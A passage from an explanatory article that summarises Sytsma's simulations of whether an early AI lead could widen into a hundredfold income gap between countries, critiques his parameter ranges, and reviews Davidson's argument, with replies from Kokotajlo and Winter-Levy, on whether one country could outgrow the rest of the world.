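These are yearly rates. If λx is −0.14 and nothing else is happening, the technology gap halves in about five years.

### When use and quality feed each other

If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, and the technology gap widens by itself. More surprisingly, a lead can widen even when the follower closes part of every gap each year.

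Suppose the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. Two equations remain:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

With both λs negative, the technology gap grows only if the leader learns more from its extra use than the follower gains by catching up. That requires z to be more than −λx/β times x. The deployment gap grows only if better technology adds more use than the follower gains, which requires z to be less than −ρ/λz times x. Both gaps can grow together only if the first of these limits is below the second, which means

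βρ > λxλz

The left side is the effect of use on quality times the effect of quality on use. The right side is the product of the two closing rates. Sytsma calls the loop between use and quality a development flywheel.

Suppose the leader is 22 percent ahead in both technology and deployment (a gap of 0.2 in each), which makes its income 49 percent higher. The follower closes 20 percent of each gap a year, so λxλz is 0.04.

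| β and ρ | βρ | Yearly change in each gap | Leader's income after 20 years, relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −10% | 1.06 times |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | None | 1.5 times |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | +10% | 19 times |

In the last row, the gaps double every seven years, so the income ratio squares over the same period. It rises from 1.5 to 2.2 by year 7, 5 by year 14, and 25 by year 21. Someone who saw only the first seven years would have little reason to expect this.

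### From income to hardware

A leader that keeps expanding its use of AI will eventually run short of chips or electricity. This slows the flywheel, but it also brings in a different loop. The leader's higher income pays for more hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more from that use, which raises its income again. The follower is poorer and can't match the spending. If investment responds quickly, this loop widens the gaps when

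βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In the example above, with β and ρ at 0.3 and every gap closing by 20 percent a year, μ has to exceed 0.08 for the gaps to grow. If μ is 0.05, they shrink, eventually halving every 14 years. If it is 0.1, they grow, but take about 23 years to double, compared with seven when hardware was plentiful.

Sytsma equates a μ of 0.1 with spending 10 percent of a country's output on AI infrastructure every year, as in a wartime mobilisation. His lower limit of 0.003 is close to actual spending in 2025, when the world was spending about $410 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of its output, on cloud infrastructure.

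Sytsma also compared economies where investment responds quickly to higher productivity with economies where it responds slowly. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but can't stop the feedback loop, because the technology gap keeps widening.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew each value at random from its range. He ran the model 500 times for each combination of four lengths of head start and both speeds of investment, for a total of 4,000 runs. The table shows how many runs were converging and how many reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. The rest were diverging more slowly.

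| Head start | Converging, fast investment | Converging, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A hundredfold gap is far outside historical experience. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. To get from equality to a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire income.

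About a fifth of the runs converge no matter how long the head start lasts. This is because, in the equations, the rates determine whether gaps grow, and the head start mostly determines how large the gaps are when growth begins.

The results also don't translate directly into the lags of four to nine months that researchers measure between American and Chinese AI models. In the simulations, a six-month head start is a period in which the leader pulls ahead in technology, deployment and hardware at once, rather than a lead of six months. At the average simulated rate, the leader would be about 28 percent ahead in each after six months, and would gain a little more as the advantage faded.

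Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx). Another 80 reached it through the hardware loop, and two through the flywheel alone. In a summary for RAND, Sytsma gives the median time to reach the gap as about ten years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

The flywheel's condition is easy to meet. When λx is negative, evenly drawn values satisfy it about 86 percent of the time. Pure flywheels are still rare because the leader's growing use soon runs into a hardware shortage, and the outcome then depends on the hardware loop's condition, which is harder to meet.

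### What a follower could do

Sytsma then reran the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap, this time letting the follower act as soon as the leader was five times as rich. One policy, *full-stack denial*, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and expansion. The other, *ecosystem containment*, uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented the hundredfold gap.

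| Policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works well against the hardware loop because it weakens several links at once. It does little against self-reinforcing technology, though this result depends on how strong the simulated policy is. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the positive values Sytsma drew average 0.25, so the technology gap continues to reinforce itself in most runs.

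Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if it began early enough, roughly twice as often as when it began at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, strength mattered a great deal, because strong denial was only slightly less effective when it started somewhat later.

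In practice, a follower might be unable to carry out the more effective policy. China could hardly cut the United States and its allies off from the supply chain for advanced chips, because they control most of it.

Under Sytsma's definition, a lead is a decisive economic advantage only if the follower's feasible policies can't restore the balance. Yet he counts every diverging run as one. In 93 percent of the hundredfold cases without self-reinforcing technology, a strong enough policy kept the gap below a hundredfold even after the leader had become five times as rich. Some of those leads may therefore not have been decisive by his definition.

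### How much the ranges decide

A large share of the simulated runs diverge, mostly because of the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew it evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about 62 percent of the runs. Since λz and λh are always negative, a positive λx is enough to make the gaps grow.

Of the other 1,500 or so runs, 82 (about 5 percent) reached a hundredfold gap. About 650 were diverging, most of them slowly. Across the whole study, when a run was diverging but fell short of a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years. Rich countries today differ by that much, and this is not considered dominance.

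The upper limit of λx comes from a calculation with several guesses in it. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. He assumes that automating research makes progress four times as fast, that half of the extra progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of it stays with the leader. This gives

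0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

which he rounds down to 0.5. The figure of one quarter has no data behind it. The result also measures how fast the leader would pull away each year, whereas λx is multiplied by the gap that already exists. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good.

Suppose the leader begins with technology 28 percent better than the follower's. If the ratio between the two grew at a steady rate of 0.5 a year, the leader's technology would be about 190 times as good as the follower's after ten years. If λx were 0.5 instead, it would be about 10^16 times as good, even without any learning from use.

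The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Sytsma could base the closing rates on earlier technologies, such as the spread of smartphones and the time it takes to build a chip factory, but he had no such evidence for β and ρ, so he let them vary from 0 to 1. A β of 1 is very strong. At that value, a leader that got twice as much work out of AI and people together as the follower would double the ratio of its technology to the follower's every year, just by learning from that use.

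Sytsma's closing rates might also be too slow. In Gan's full model, the follower closes about 11 percent of the gap each month by learning from the leader, a rate of roughly 1.3 a year. Sytsma's fastest rate for the technology gap is 0.30. The comparison is rough, because Gan measures the best AI models rather than a whole economy's technology and treats the leader's accelerating research separately. Sytsma's λx combines that acceleration with copying, so it could be positive even if copying were fast.

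Sytsma says the runs show what could happen under different assumptions and are not a forecast, so a figure such as 50 percent isn't the probability of a decisive economic advantage. His more useful result is that a lead can widen without self-improving AI, most likely through the hardware loop in his model.

He advises governments to watch whether the feedbacks are getting stronger, as well as who has the best model. This may be hard. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the gap between American and Chinese models could be growing on one measure and shrinking on a very similar one.

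### Very large gaps and human workers

Sytsma's equations are linear, so each force stays proportional to the gap, however large the gap becomes. He describes this as an approximation near a reference point, but his simulations apply it to gaps of a hundredfold and more. In a footnote, he accepts that a follower might catch up proportionally faster when it is further behind, because it would have more to copy. Fewer leads would then widen, and those that did would settle at "a very large, but finite" gap.

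The gap can stop growing before it becomes very large. In the earlier example, with β and ρ at 0.3, suppose the follower closes 20 percent of a very small gap each year, but 30 percent when the leader is 2.7 times ahead. The gaps then stop growing at that point, with the leader about seven times as rich. If the follower's catch-up rate rose less as the gap widened, the gap would grow much larger. A follower could also become worse at catching up as it fell behind, if it no longer understood the leader's technology well enough to copy it.

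Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so each extra unit of AI labour is as useful as the last, but relaxes this assumption in an appendix. If AI provides a fifth of a country's effective labour, for instance, 10 percent more AI adds only about 2 percent to the total. The loops that run through deployment weaken in proportion. Multiplying the βρ of 0.09 from the example by a fifth gives 0.018, below the threshold of 0.04, so the gaps would close. If AI provided half of the labour, the product would be 0.045 and the gaps would grow. The flywheel may therefore start only after AI is doing much of the work.

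The model also leaves out other countries, alliances and most trade. A developer can learn from its users abroad, so American developers could gain from heavy use of their models in Singapore even if firms at home adopted AI slowly. Customers may also be less loyal than the feedback loop requires. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), says people had to join Facebook if their friends were there, but can switch from ChatGPT to Claude fairly easily. He expects the best model to matter a great deal for cybersecurity and espionage, while most of the economy gets by with cheaper ones.

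### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Sytsma cites a related argument by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the study on a software intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could come to dominate through economic growth alone. He calls his conclusions speculative.

Today a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, it could build workers too, and they would produce more output to build still more. Davidson argues that growth would then keep speeding up as the economy expanded. A country that began with a larger economy would be further along the same path and so growing faster, which would widen its lead.

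A footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gives a numerical example of this. If one economy is 50 percent larger than another and both grow by 3 percent a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead as growth accelerates, so once output doubles every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times the size of the smaller economy. By the same arithmetic, a country only six months ahead would need output to double every month to become 64 times as large.

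Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster than it does. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States over 70 percent. The comparison is weak because Britain started at 1 percent and took four centuries to reach 8 percent. An alliance is more plausible, since by Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output.

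No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about making chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. He thinks a government might accept this if growth were fast enough to make up the loss quickly, or might cut its trade ties gradually instead.

The members of a winning bloc would also have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, and a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

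Economists dispute whether growth would accelerate at all. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that results like Davidson's depend on a small difference in assumed returns. Growth accelerates without limit if doubling all its inputs slightly more than doubles output, but eventually slows if output slightly less than doubles. Davidson himself notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

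Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a wager on whether American output per person will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner. At those stakes, MacAskill's side would break even on average with a one-in-five chance of winning.

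### Copying during an industrial explosion

Davidson is fairly convinced by one objection to his argument, that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American companies would earn the most by selling AI services wherever there are factories and workers. If an American AI system taught workers in a German factory to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany, and so would much of the knowledge of how to make them. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid very profitable sales. Davidson thinks a leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks an alliance against authoritarian countries is the most likely to try, since it could build on existing controls on chips.

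In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo replied that such an effort would hardly be necessary. If AI made progress 100 times as fast in the leading country, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take apart a new product and copy it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that other countries would also have AI, which should speed up copying as much as inventing.

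Davidson and Kokotajlo came to agree that the outcome depends on how good the followers' AI is. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead during a very fast intelligence explosion could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think faster and are much smarter. But he expects software progress to slow eventually, which would let followers get equally good AI with years of factory-building still to come. Kokotajlo expects the factories to multiply so quickly that the leader would have more than half of the world's useful economy before the followers catch up.

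How fast robots and factories can build more of themselves is therefore very important. Davidson first estimated that they would take about a year to double once AI could do all human work. He also considered a company starting with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before rivals caught up. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. After the exchange, he would still bet against this, but he thought it more plausible than before because the company's AI would be much better by the end of a software intelligence explosion.

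Existing companies could also demand a large share of the gains. ASML, for example, might refuse a poor offer from the leader and wait six months to make a deal with the follower. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI could buy the company, steal its data or hire away its staff. Davidson doubts this, since ASML already guards against theft and even a very capable newcomer would need months to rebuild ASML's factories.

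A temporary economic lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim something that nobody could take back. Davidson's example is space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that took control of the rest would have far more energy than all the others. But if each country could claim space only in proportion to its economy, claiming it would preserve the leader's share without increasing it.

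In the same discussion, Winter-Levy objected that Davidson's essay left out military responses. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States can't dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. By that measure, even the hundredfold gap in Sytsma's simulations would not be enough to dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Davidson replied that an economy so far ahead would eventually develop technology that could disable its rivals' nuclear forces. He admitted that this was more speculative and that his essay should have addressed it.
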